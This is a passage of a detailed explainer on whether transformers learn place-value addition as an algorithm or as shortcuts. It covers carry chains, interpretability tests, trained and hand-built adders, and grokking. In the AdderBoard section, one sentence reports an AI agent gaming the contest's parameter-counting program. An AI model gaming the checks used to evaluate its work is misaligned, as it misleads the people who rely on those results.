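# Place value in transformers, and whether neural networks learn algorithms or shortcuts

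## What is place value, and what would count as learning it?

Place value is the rule that a digit's worth depends on its position in a number. In 352, the 3 stands for 300, the 5 for 50 and the 2 for 2. This rule lets us write any whole number with ten symbols, and a person who can add two single digits and carry a 1 can add numbers of any length. Neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from large sets of numbers adjusted during training on examples, can also come to add, but it is less obvious what method they have learned. A network may have learned the schoolbook method, another exact method, or a rule that works only on most sums.

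Researchers have studied this mainly in transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Some studies use small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) explain in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that addition suits this research because anyone can compute the right answer, and it is clear in advance which sums are hard. For most other tasks nobody knows the correct algorithm, so an account of a network's inner workings may look plausible without being right.

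### Digits, columns and carries

The base of a number system is the number of different digits it uses. Each place is worth the base times the place to its right, so in base 10 the places are worth 1, 10, 100 and so on. In base 2 they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the numeral 100 means four. Roman numerals don't use place value, so C means a hundred wherever it stands.

Long addition goes through the columns from right to left. Write a_j and b_j for the two digits in column j, counting from the right, c_j for the carry that comes into the column, and s_j for the answer digit. Then:

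```
s_j     = (a_j + b_j + c_j) mod 10
c_(j+1) = 1 if a_j + b_j + c_j is at least 10, otherwise 0
```

The first carry, c_1, is 0, and "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, so that 13 mod 10 is 3. The same two lines hold in any other base, with that base in place of 10. For 555 + 448 they give:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
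| 1 (units) | 5 + 8 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (tens) | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (hundreds) | 5 + 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 (thousands) | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum of 555 and 448 is 1003. The tens and hundreds are the hard part, because in both the column sum (the two digits alone, without the carry) is 9. A column sum of 8 or less never sends a carry to the left, and a column sum of 10 or more always does. A column sum of 9 sends a carry only if it receives one from the right. A run of such columns is called a carry chain, and it allows a small change in the rightmost digit to change every digit of the answer. For example, replacing 448 with 444 changes the answer from 1003 to 999.

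Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, point out that this compact procedure reduces addition over infinitely many integers to adding single digits, plus one rule for carrying. In base 10, each of the two digits has ten possible values and the carry has two, so 200 cases cover everything that can happen in a column. Fully learning place value would mean having something equivalent to that list of cases, applying it the same way in every column, and linking the columns correctly.

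### How a transformer answers a sum

A transformer receives text as tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and the breaks between tokens may not line up with place value. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, describe how GPT-5's tokeniser splits a run of digits into threes from the left, with any one or two remaining digits in a last token. The number 1003 becomes "100" and "3", so the token "100" stands for a thousand here and for a hundred elsewhere. They also found strong evidence that Claude Opus 4.1 uses a similar scheme and that Gemini 2.5 has one token per digit. Small transformers trained only on arithmetic often have one token per digit as well.

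The token "5" doesn't show whether it means five, fifty or five hundred, so the network has to work that out from the token's position. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021), a model given ordinary decimal numbers barely learned to add two-digit numbers, and got no sums right at five digits or more. Models did far better when the input marked each digit's place explicitly, for example by putting 100 next to the 3 in 352.

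*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to the tokens next. The network turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Each token's position has a residual stream, a running total that starts as the embedding. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. An MLP layer works on each position separately and consists of many neurons. Each neuron becomes active for some pattern in the residual stream and then adds a fixed list of numbers to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. All these intermediate values are called activations.

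For 555 + 448, with one token per digit, an attention head could bring the units digits 5 and 8 together at one position. An MLP layer at that position could then turn the pair into "write 3, carry 1". The parts are able to do this, but experiments are needed to show whether trained networks use them this way.

After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits have a higher probability of coming next. The chosen token is added to the end of the input, and the network runs again to produce the next one.

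So the answer comes out from left to right, while long addition runs from right to left. In the example, the first digit of 1003 depends on the 5 + 8 in the units column. A network that prints the answer straight away must work out the whole carry chain before it prints anything, using a fixed number of layers. This is possible in principle, since there are exact methods that work out all the carries in parallel. A language model can also write out its working first, so that each carry it writes becomes part of the input for the next step.

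### Table, shortcut, heuristics or algorithm

Suppose that a network reads "555 + 448 =" and prints 1003. The correct answer alone leaves open how the network got there.

It might hold a memorised table, with a separate entry for every pair of numbers it can answer. A table for all pairs of numbers up to 999 needs a million entries, or about half that if the order of the two numbers does not matter. For longer numbers, tables soon become impractical. Quirke and colleagues count ten billion possible five-digit questions, while one of their networks has about ten million adjustable numbers. They also trained on fresh random sums at every step. A network that is nearly always right under those conditions must be computing something rather than only looking up answers.

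A network might instead have a statistical shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. One of its examples is an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but depends on the grass behind them, and so misclassifies a cow on a beach. A similar shortcut for addition would be to work out each carry from only the two digits in the column to the right, ignoring any carry into that column. For two random numbers from 000 to 999, this gives the right answer 91% of the time. On 555 + 448 it gives 903 instead of 1003, because the tens column receives a carry from 5 + 8 but the hundreds column receives none, since 5 + 4 is less than 10 without that carry.

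Real networks make this mistake. Quirke and colleagues describe an earlier one-layer transformer that reached 99% accuracy but answered 555 + 446 with 0901 (the correct sum is 1001). Its overall accuracy was higher than the crude rule could achieve, so it presumably handled some chains of carries correctly, but on this sum it gave the same wrong answer as the crude rule.

A third possibility is a set of heuristics. A heuristic in this sense responds to one feature of the input and favours a set of answers, without fixing the answer alone. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, give the example of a neuron in the language model Llama3-8B that becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. On 226 − 68 it raises the logits of the numbers in that range, among them the right answer, 158. For 555 + 448 one can imagine three such rules:

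- The first number is in the 550s and the second in the 440s, which favours answers from about 990 to 1010.
- The last digits are 5 and 8, which favours answers that end in 3.
- The first number is divisible by 3 and the second leaves a remainder of 1, which favours answers that leave a remainder of 1.

Only 993 and 1003 fit both the range and the last digit. The remainder rule separates them, since 993 is divisible by 3 and 1003 is not. 1003 has the highest total score, so this method gives the right answer without carrying.

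Last, the network might run an algorithm, meaning a procedure with steps that someone can name and test, which gives the right answer for every input in a stated range. The column method is one example, and it would produce 1003 through the three carries in the table above. Other exact procedures would also count. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic state" for the known intermediate quantities of an algorithm, which in long addition are the carries and the digits of the answer. If a network uses the column method, those quantities should exist somewhere in its activations, and changing one of them should change the answer as it would in the column method.

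The borders between these categories are not sharp. A big enough collection of heuristics could be right on every three-digit sum, and if someone could state exactly how the rules combine, it would be hard to deny that the collection was an algorithm for those sums. The stated range matters for the same reason, since a procedure can be exact up to 15 digits and undefined at 16.

"Shortcut" has a second meaning in this literature, nearly the opposite of the one above. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) use it for exact solutions that take far fewer sequential steps than the obvious procedure. Their simplest example is finding whether the number of "on" switches in a row is odd or even. One can go along the row and flip a bit at every "on" switch, which takes as many steps as there are switches, or count all the "on" switches at once and take the remainder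 on division by 2. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any process with a fixed, finite memory using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Carrying is such a process, because the only information passed from one column to the next is whether the carry is 0 or 1.

"Parallel shortcut" is a convenient name for the exact kind. Taken literally, Liu and colleagues' definition also admits an enormous memorised table, so they consider only networks of moderate size. The two meanings overlap in one respect, because the parallel shortcuts their networks learned often failed on inputs longer than those in training. A solution can therefore be exact in form at one length but unreliable at longer ones.

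### Tests that can tell them apart

The easiest test is accuracy on held-out sums, which the network did not see in training. If 555 + 448 was not among the training sums and the network still answers 1003, it did not look the answer up. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) used 12,288 of its task's 16,384 pairs of binary numbers for training and held out the other 4,096. It also included a control task in which the answers had no relation to the inputs. A network can learn the training pairs in such a task only by memorising them, and it can do no better than guess on the held-out pairs.

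Held-out accuracy does little to detect shortcuts, though. Geirhos and colleagues explain that test examples drawn in the same way as the training examples contain the same regularities, so a rule that exploits those regularities also scores well on the test. The neighbouring-column rule would score about 91% on new three-digit sums, just as it did on the old ones.

One remedy is to test on rare, hard cases where the suspected shortcut and the true rule give different answers. For addition, these are sums with long carry chains. Quirke and colleagues estimate that the deepest chains occur in only about 3 of every 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so a network can fail on all of them and still score almost perfectly on random sums. The pair 555 + 444 = 999 and 555 + 445 = 1000 is a compact test, because only a network that carries through the whole chain will answer both correctly.

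Longer inputs are another way to tell the candidates apart. A network trained on numbers of up to three digits can be tested on 5555 + 4448, which is 10003. A table has no entry for this sum, but the column rule still works because it doesn't depend on length. Success on longer inputs, usually called length generalisation, is strong evidence that the network has learned a general procedure. Failure is weaker evidence that it has not, since the network may have an exact method that works only at the digit positions it saw in training.

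A model's wrong answers can be as informative as its right ones. Bie and colleagues sort the errors of large language models partly by what went wrong in the columns. In a misalignment error, the answer fits a sum in which one number has shifted by a column. For example, 5998 is a misaligned answer to 555 + 448 because it equals 5550 + 448. In a close carry error, the model misses a carry from a column that totals exactly 10, or adds one from a column that totals exactly 9, counting any incoming carry. Answering 903 to 555 + 448 is a close carry error because it misses the carry from the tens column, where 5 + 4 + 1 = 10.

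*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, reported that the model often failed to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was attempting the computation "rather than memorizing a table". This is a fair argument against a memorized table, but it does not distinguish a faulty algorithm from a statistical shortcut, because the neighbouring-column rule also misses carries.

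The remaining tests examine the network's internals. One uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from the network's activations. To look for a carry into the hundreds column, a researcher runs many sums through the network, labels each one "carry" or "no carry", trains the probe on the activations, and checks whether it labels new sums correctly, such as 555 + 448 (carry) and 555 + 444 (no carry). *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trains a separate probe for each layer to find the earliest one where a carry or an answer digit can be read.

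*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the method's main weaknesses. A probe may memorise patterns of its own, which researchers can check by retraining it on randomly shuffled labels and seeing how much worse it does. More seriously, a probe can read a quantity from the activations even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers train the probe separately from the network, so a good score shows only that the activations correlate with the carry.

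Researchers have to interfere with a network to find out what it uses. Ablation removes a part's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. If a network without a certain attention head still gets 123 + 456 right, where no column carries, but answers 555 + 448 with 993, then that head probably has something to do with carrying. Researchers also do the reverse, replacing the contribution of every part outside a chosen subset with its average. If the network can still do the task, the subset is a candidate for the circuit, the parts that carry out the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that some networks have backup parts that become active when the usual part is missing, which can make an important part look less important than it is.

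Activation patching is more selective. It copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another and leaves everything else in place. For example, the units column produces a carry in 555 + 448 but not in 555 + 444, so we can copy the activation thought to represent that carry from the first run into the second. If the network uses the column method and the activation does represent the carry, the units digit should stay 9, the carry should pass through the tens and hundreds, and the output should be 1009. Neither sum equals 1009, so the network is unlikely to produce it for any other reason. Heimersheim and Nanda add that the direction of copying matters. Patching from a run with the wanted behaviour into one without it tests whether a part of the network is sufficient for the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether it is necessary.

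These tests gave very different results in Dalton's experiment on the language model Olmo-3-7B. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then patched activations between pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that a successful swap would change a single digit of the answer. The main version of the patch never produced the predicted answer in 64 such pairs. The carry may be spread over more of the network than the patch covered, or the model may not depend on a textbook carry at all, and the result doesn't show which. Even a successful patch would be open to some dispute, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a proof that complicated enough interventions can match a network to any suitable algorithm.

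## Can a transformer learn long addition with carries?

A transformer that writes the leading digit first has to work out the whole carry chain before it writes anything, and longer sums can have longer chains. In 36,472,815 + 13,527,186, a carry starts in the units column and passes through six columns whose digits add up to 9, so the answer is 50,000,001. If the second number ended in 4 instead of 6, the answer would be 49,999,999.

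Carrying by hand takes one step per column. A transformer has the same number of layers for an eight-digit sum as for an eighty-digit one, so a network that handled one column per layer would run out of layers on long numbers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) cites a theorem that one run through the network can therefore compute only what logic gates arranged in a fixed number of stages can compute, however long the input is.

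Computer hardware has a similar problem. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (2025) describes two standard designs. A ripple-carry adder passes the carry from column to column, so its running time grows with the number of digits. A carry-lookahead adder first works out, for every column at once, whether that column will start a carry or pass one on, so it can process groups of columns in parallel.

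### Working out all the carries at once

The parallel method begins by giving each column a label that doesn't depend on its incoming carry:

- 1, for a certain carry, if the two digits sum to 10 or more.
- 0, for no carry, if they sum to 8 or less.
- U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9.

Nothing comes into the units column, so a sum of 9 there gets a 0. The next step is to combine the labels of neighbouring columns. With X for the label on the left and Y for the label on the right, the rule is:

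```
X ∘ Y = Y   if X is U
X ∘ Y = X   otherwise
```

The carry out of a pair of columns is the left column's value if that value is certain (1 or 0), and the right column's value if the left is uncertain (U). The result is again 1, 0 or U, so the same rule can combine pairs into groups of four, and those into groups of eight.

This works because the operation is associative, meaning that (X ∘ Y) ∘ Z always equals X ∘ (Y ∘ Z). Either way, the result is the leftmost label that isn't U, or U if there is none. The labels have to stay in order, but the grouping is free, and different groups can be combined at the same time. For the sum above:

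```
labels      0   U   U   U   U   U   U   1
round 1       0       U       U       1
round 2           0               1
round 3                   0
```

The final 0 means no carry leaves the leading column, so the answer has eight digits. The carry into the leading column comes from the other seven labels, which combine to 1, also in three rounds. The leading digit is therefore 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Since each round halves the number of groups, a thousand columns need only ten rounds. *Smaller Circuits for Bit Addition* (2025) cites the Brent–Kung adder, a hardware design for binary numbers whose depth grows logarithmically with the number of digits and whose size grows in proportion to it.

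This is a parallel shortcut in the sense of Liu and colleagues, who name adders as a special case of their results. Each label can be read as a function from the incoming carry to the outgoing one. The label 1 always returns a carry, 0 never does, and U returns what it receives. Combining labels means composing these functions. Liu and colleagues prove their general theorem the same way, by composing the steps of a process in groups and then computing its state at each step.

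There is an even quicker way to work out carries. A run of labels always reduces to its leftmost certain one, so the carry into any column is the label of the nearest column to its right that doesn't sum to 9. *Quantum Advantage with Adaptive Shallow Circuits* (2026) uses the same fact for blocks of binary columns, where a carry enters a block if some earlier block produces one and every block in between passes it on.

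An attention head can find the column that decides a carry in a single layer, by putting nearly all its attention on that column. Liu and colleagues give a one-layer construction for memory of this kind, which some inputs overwrite and others leave unchanged. The construction is one of two building blocks in their proof that many processes need only a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. Two layers could therefore be enough to compute the carries, one to label the columns and one to find the deciding column for each carry.

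Training may not find a solution even when one exists. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 different processes over sequences of 100 inputs. For every process, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same length, but training was unstable, and some runs got worse with further training.

### Why high accuracy is weak evidence

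Even a crude rule scores well on random sums, because long carry chains are rare. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 sum to 10 or more, 45 sum to 8 or less, and 10 sum to 9. The neighbouring-column rule ignores any carry into the neighbouring column, so it goes wrong only if the digits there sum to 9 and the column also receives a carry.

Let p be the probability that a column far from the right-hand end receives a carry. The digits in the column to its right sum to 10 or more with probability 0.45, which always produces a carry. They sum to 9 with probability 0.1, which produces a carry only if that column receives one, and this happens with probability p. So p = 0.45 + 0.1p, which gives p = 0.5. The rule cannot carry through even one column that sums to 9, yet it gets only 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the digits wrong in a long random sum.

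The errors become rarer still if the rule can use more columns. The same calculation gives these figures for random sums:

| Columns used to the right | Digits wrong in a long sum | Five-digit sums wrong | Ten-digit sums wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% | 35% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.35% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.3% |

A rule that uses three columns would get almost all random ten-digit sums right, but it would fail whenever a carry had to pass through three columns that each add up to 9.

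Before transformers existed, *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) described adders that answered more than 99% of long random sums correctly but failed on sums with long carry chains. The adders were Neural GPUs, networks that apply the same layers more times to longer inputs. The researchers trained a decimal adder from 1,121 random starting points and recorded how long a carry chain each network could handle before it was wrong more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, this happened at between 7 and 9 carries, a length that almost never turns up in a random test set.

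Long chains of carries almost never turn up in a random training set, so a network gets little pressure to learn them. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that networks learn the strongest statistical patterns first, in an order that has little to do with the schoolbook method. In the study, small transformers added four numbers of up to three digits each. They learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when they had to write the units digit first.

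Zhao and colleagues explain this by looking at which input digits help predict the answer on their own. The hundreds digit of one input helps predict the thousands digit of the answer, because bigger inputs give bigger totals. No single input digit helps predict the lower digits of the answer, because the other three numbers completely mask its effect. But once the carry out of a column is known, the input digits in that column do help predict the answer digit there. A network that has learned the leading digits of the answer has partial information about that carry, so it can start learning the next digit down.

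To test this, they replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, most error rates on the lower digits were still near chance. They also kept the correct answers but gave the network no training signal for the thousands digit, and again it did not learn the other three.

### One layer and two columns

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that added five-digit numbers. After training on about 1.8 million questions, it was about 99% accurate, but it answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

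They found that the network works out each digit of the answer separately, just before writing it. For the thousands digit, one head brings in the two thousands digits, another the hundreds digits and the third the tens digits. According to Quirke and Barez, the heads supply the following:

- From the thousands column, the last digit of the column sum, which has ten possible values.
- From the hundreds column, whether it carries, sums to 9, or neither.
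- From the tens column, whether it carries.

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and each has one correct digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP layer has memorised all 60, though they did not confirm this by experiment. They have better evidence for what the heads do. They ablated one head at a time and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the right answer. On sums without carries, removing the head for the column's own digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

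A network that works like this is using a two-column rule. It should get 45 + 55 = 100 right, where the carry passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, and fail on 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. Quirke and Barez found this pattern. A later one-layer network, which Quirke and colleagues trained to reproduce the result, also fits the rule. It failed on 12,621 of a million questions, or 1.26%, close to the 1.35% in the table above for random sums.

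The fit isn't perfect. Quirke and Barez say that the network spends extra computation on the first two answer digits in a way they could not work out. Also, their written version of the rule would answer 555 + 446 with 0001, not with 0901, the one-column rule's answer. (*The Lookahead Limitation*, a 2025 paper on language models, reports a one-column limit there.)

Quirke and colleagues tried several ways to fix the one-layer design. More training examples with long chains made training faster but did not lower the final loss. Using four or five heads instead of three did not help, and neither did adding text between the question and the answer to give the network more steps before its first digit. Two layers with two heads each were not enough either. The smallest design that lowered the loss significantly had two layers with three heads each.

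### Adding in the first layer, carrying in the second

In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) looked at what a second layer contributes. His main networks added pairs of numbers with totals below 1000. They predicted all three answer digits at the same time, so they couldn't use one answer digit to work out another. One-layer networks did not reach perfect accuracy. In one that Kruthoff examined, the activations never separated the sums that needed a carry at a given position from those that didn't. Two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy in all six training runs.

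In the two-layer networks, attention in the first layer brings together the digits of each column. By the end of that layer, the activations form three groups, for column sums below 9, exactly 9, and at least 10, which match the three labels used in the parallel method. Attention in the second layer then moves information from each column to the one on its left, which determines which columns receive a carry, and the last MLP layer adds the 1.

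Kruthoff checked this by ablating the last MLP layer. Digits that needed no carry were still right 89% to 99% of the time, but digits that needed one were nearly always too low by exactly 1. In sums where only the tens column carried, for example, the hundreds digit was right 14% of the time, and adding 1 corrected the other 86%.

He also removed the more important of the two heads in the second layer. The network still got every digit that needed a carry right, but it wrongly added a carry to between 42% and 69% of the tens and hundreds digits that didn't need one, depending on the kind of sum. These rates varied widely between training runs. So this head provides the information that distinguishes digits that need a carry from those that don't, while the MLP layer does the adding.

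*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in a four-layer network trained on two-digit sums with a penalty for using more attention links. The first layer matched each answer digit with the right input digits, and the second computed the carry when there was one.

These sums are too short to show whether a network can handle a long chain of carries. With totals below 1000, a carry can pass through at most one column whose digits add up to 9, the tens, so a two-column rule would never make a mistake. Kruthoff reached the same conclusion with four-digit sums, but those sums allow chains only one column longer.

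### Networks that carry through long chains

Quirke and Barez then worked with Clement Neo on longer sums. They trained 46 small transformers: 16 for addition, 7 for subtraction and 23 for both. Each model handled numbers of one fixed length, between 5 and 15 digits. All but one of the addition-only models had two layers. To make hard cases common, they altered 60% of the training questions. For addition, they picked random columns and changed one of the two digits in each so that the column summed to 9.

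Each network then answered a million test questions, and 29 of the 46 got fewer than ten wrong, including every two-layer adder for 5 to 13 digits. The 15-digit adder made ten errors, and the 14-digit adder made 199.

Even a million random questions contain few very long carry chains. A carry starts in the units column and passes through all nine others in fewer than one in a billion random ten-digit sums. The error counts are therefore weak evidence of how the networks handle the longest chains. Better evidence is that the networks solve sums built to contain long chains, such as 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003, and that their internals have the parts needed to do so.

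From those internals, Quirke and colleagues derived an exact method with three subtasks. They number the columns from 0 for the units:

- SA is the last digit of the column sum, without any incoming carry.
- ST is the column's label: 1, 0 or U.
- SV is the carry that actually leaves the column, once every uncertainty is resolved.

To get from ST to SV, they use a function called TriAdd, which is the combination rule ∘ from above. The carry out of the hundreds column, for instance, is SV2 = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST2, ST1), ST0). Each answer digit is then the last digit of SA plus the SV of the column to its right. For 27,364 + 12,638 = 40,002, the values are:

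| Column | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 + 1 | 7 + 2 | 3 + 6 | 6 + 3 | 4 + 8 |
| SA | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ST | 0 | U | U | U | 1 |
| SV | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In column 2, TriAdd(U, U) gives U, and TriAdd(U, 1) gives 1. A two-column rule would omit the carries into columns 3 and 4 and produce 39,002.

A network that reads from left to right can label the higher columns as soon as their digits appear, and the order of the brackets lets it combine those labels before it has seen the units. The result may stay uncertain until the last digit arrives, but it is the same as it would be from right to left because TriAdd is associative.

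Quirke and colleagues tested whether the networks work this way. They called each attention head or MLP layer at one token position a node. A program searched every accurate network for nodes that could do each subtask, and ablated the candidates to check whether the expected digits went wrong. All 27 accurate networks that could add had every required subtask, in an order the method allows. The heads that did each subtask differed from network to network.

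In four of these networks they also used activation patching. They swapped in activations from another sum so that only the deciding carry changed, and only the answer digit that depended on it changed. When the other sum had the same carry, the digit didn't change. Dalton looked for this kind of result in Olmo-3-7B and didn't get it. They then shifted the carry signal gradually from one value to the other, and the output switched abruptly, as it should if the signal stands for yes or no.

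They also tested whether the nodes they had found are enough to do addition. In a five-digit adder, they kept 48 of 152 nodes and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The network retained 0.94 of its original accuracy. This fell to 0.62 under resample ablation, which replaces a node's activation with one from a different sum. That test is harsher because the replaced nodes feed in misleading values. When they kept 48 random nodes instead, the figure was 0.00 under both methods. The chosen nodes clearly account for most of the network's accuracy, though the drop to 0.62 means the others may also contribute.

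In the method as described, the network settles every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but probes found the resolved carries later, near the position where the network writes the corresponding digit. Quirke and colleagues also did not show that any single head picks out the column that decides a carry. So it is unclear whether the networks find the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9, combine labels step by step, or do something in between.

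Subtraction went less well. Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met the threshold, and chance played a large part. One six-digit network made 2 errors in a million, while another that differed only in its random starting point made 3,889.

The list of useful nodes was also incomplete for subtraction. With only the listed nodes, a six-digit network that handled both addition and subtraction kept about half its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer and 0.37 on those with a negative answer. The missing nodes were attention heads that deliver the borrow, which is subtraction's version of the carry. Several heads do this together, so ablating them one at a time had almost no effect. Restoring about ten of these nodes raised both figures to at least 0.94.

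These networks are also small, with about ten million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each adds only numbers of the length it was trained on, so the results do not show that they could add longer ones. Quirke and colleagues do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

### Adders built by hand

People can also set a transformer's weights by hand instead of training them. A hand-built transformer that adds correctly proves that a transformer of that size can represent addition, whether or not training would find those weights.

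AdderBoard is a contest, run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. It began when he gave the same task to two AI coding agents, which trained adders with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. Entries must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the test program also includes ten edge cases, among them the longest carry chains. The 99% threshold alone would be a weak test, because a three-column rule gets about 99.7% of random ten-digit sums right, but the leading entries score 100%.

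By April 2026, the smallest hand-built entry on the contest's page had 10 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) later reported a 5-parameter design, which an AI agent produced in an eight-minute run. The design answered all 10,010 test sums correctly. In its next session, however, the agent found a way to game the program that counts parameters. The counts also depend heavily on AdderBoard's rules, under which a reused weight counts only once and fixed position signals are not counted.

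Many of these designs have an easier task than the networks above, because the contest lets entries write the units digit first. A network can then work out each carry from the previous column and the answer digit it wrote there, however long the chain of carries. If the previous column sums to 9, for example, an answer digit of 0 means a carry came in and was passed on, while a 9 means there was no carry. The 5-parameter design relies on this kind of feedback for its carries.

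The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter design that writes the leading digit first. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one position to the next, so adding up the weighted digits gives the total of the two numbers without carrying from column to column. For 27,364 + 12,638, the network would hold a value that represents 40,002. At each step it writes the largest digit that fits into what remains, then subtracts that digit's place value. Here it would write 4 (after some leading zeros), which leaves 2 for the other places.

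This design is exact only as far as numerical precision allows. It needs 64-bit numbers to hold an eleven-digit total, because 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven digits. The post's author doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this solution through training.

A language model can also contain an exact calculator. In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) had an AI agent write small modules directly as weights and attach them to existing language models. One module, a calculator, raised accuracy on multiplying four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100%.

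So a network's small size doesn't prevent it from adding exactly. It is less clear whether a single layer can do so with the leading digit first, since the 36-parameter design has two layers.

Trained adders need somewhat more parameters than hand-built ones. The smallest trained entry on AdderBoard's page had 62 parameters, and *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports one with 57 that answers all 10,010 test sums correctly. This model writes the units digit first. Its training began with short numbers and many sums with long carry chains, whose share then fell on a fixed schedule.

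In an earlier version of the recipe, fewer training examples had long chains, and their share dropped whenever accuracy rose. Only about one in ten random starting points led to a working adder. With more long-chain examples and the fixed schedule, a network of almost the same size succeeded from all three starting points that Zarechnev tried. Three runs are a small sample, and two things changed at once, but the result agrees with Quirke and colleagues' experience that long-chain examples speed up learning in a network that can use them.

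## What methods do networks find for modular addition?

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps only the remainder. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With modulus 10, the task is the same as adding one column in long addition and ignoring the carry, so 7 + 8 gives 5. Quirke and colleagues' networks compute this quantity, called SA, in every column.

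Researchers use modular addition because the task is small enough to analyse completely. With modulus 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so they can run a network on all of them and record every activation. The usual set-up gives each number from 0 to 112 its own token, so the network never sees digits. It has to learn how the numbers relate, even that 8 comes after 7, from the training sums alone. These experiments show how a network might handle a single column, but they don't test place value or carrying.

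### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small two-layer transformers on part of an operation's table and tested them on the rest. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division mod 97. (Leaving out zero, this is subtraction mod 96 with the numbers renamed, so the two are the same task for a network given only symbols.) The network got nearly all the training questions right in under 1,000 steps, by memorising them. On the other half, it improved very little until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

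The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In another of their tasks, when 25–30% of the table was used for training, each 1% reduction in training data increased the time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracies rose more closely together.

Weight decay is a common training method that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. They left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin.

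### Adding angles: the clock method

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums mod 113 for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. It memorised the training sums early and generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Write p for the modulus and k for the frequency, the number of times that the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle. Since 2π is a full turn, the method is:

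```
angle of a:         A = 2πka/p   (held as cos A and sin A)
angle of b:         B = 2πkb/p   (held as cos B and sin B)
adding the angles:  cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
                    sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B
score of answer c:  the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over a few values of k
```

Each cosine in the score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or p.

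For 7 + 8 mod 10 with k = 1, each number is 36° further round than the last, so 7 sits at 252° and 8 at 288°. The cosine and sine are −0.309 and −0.951 for 7, and 0.309 and −0.951 for 8. The identities give a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 for the sum. That is the point at 180°, where 5 sits. The scores of all ten candidates, for k = 1 and k = 3, are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
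|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
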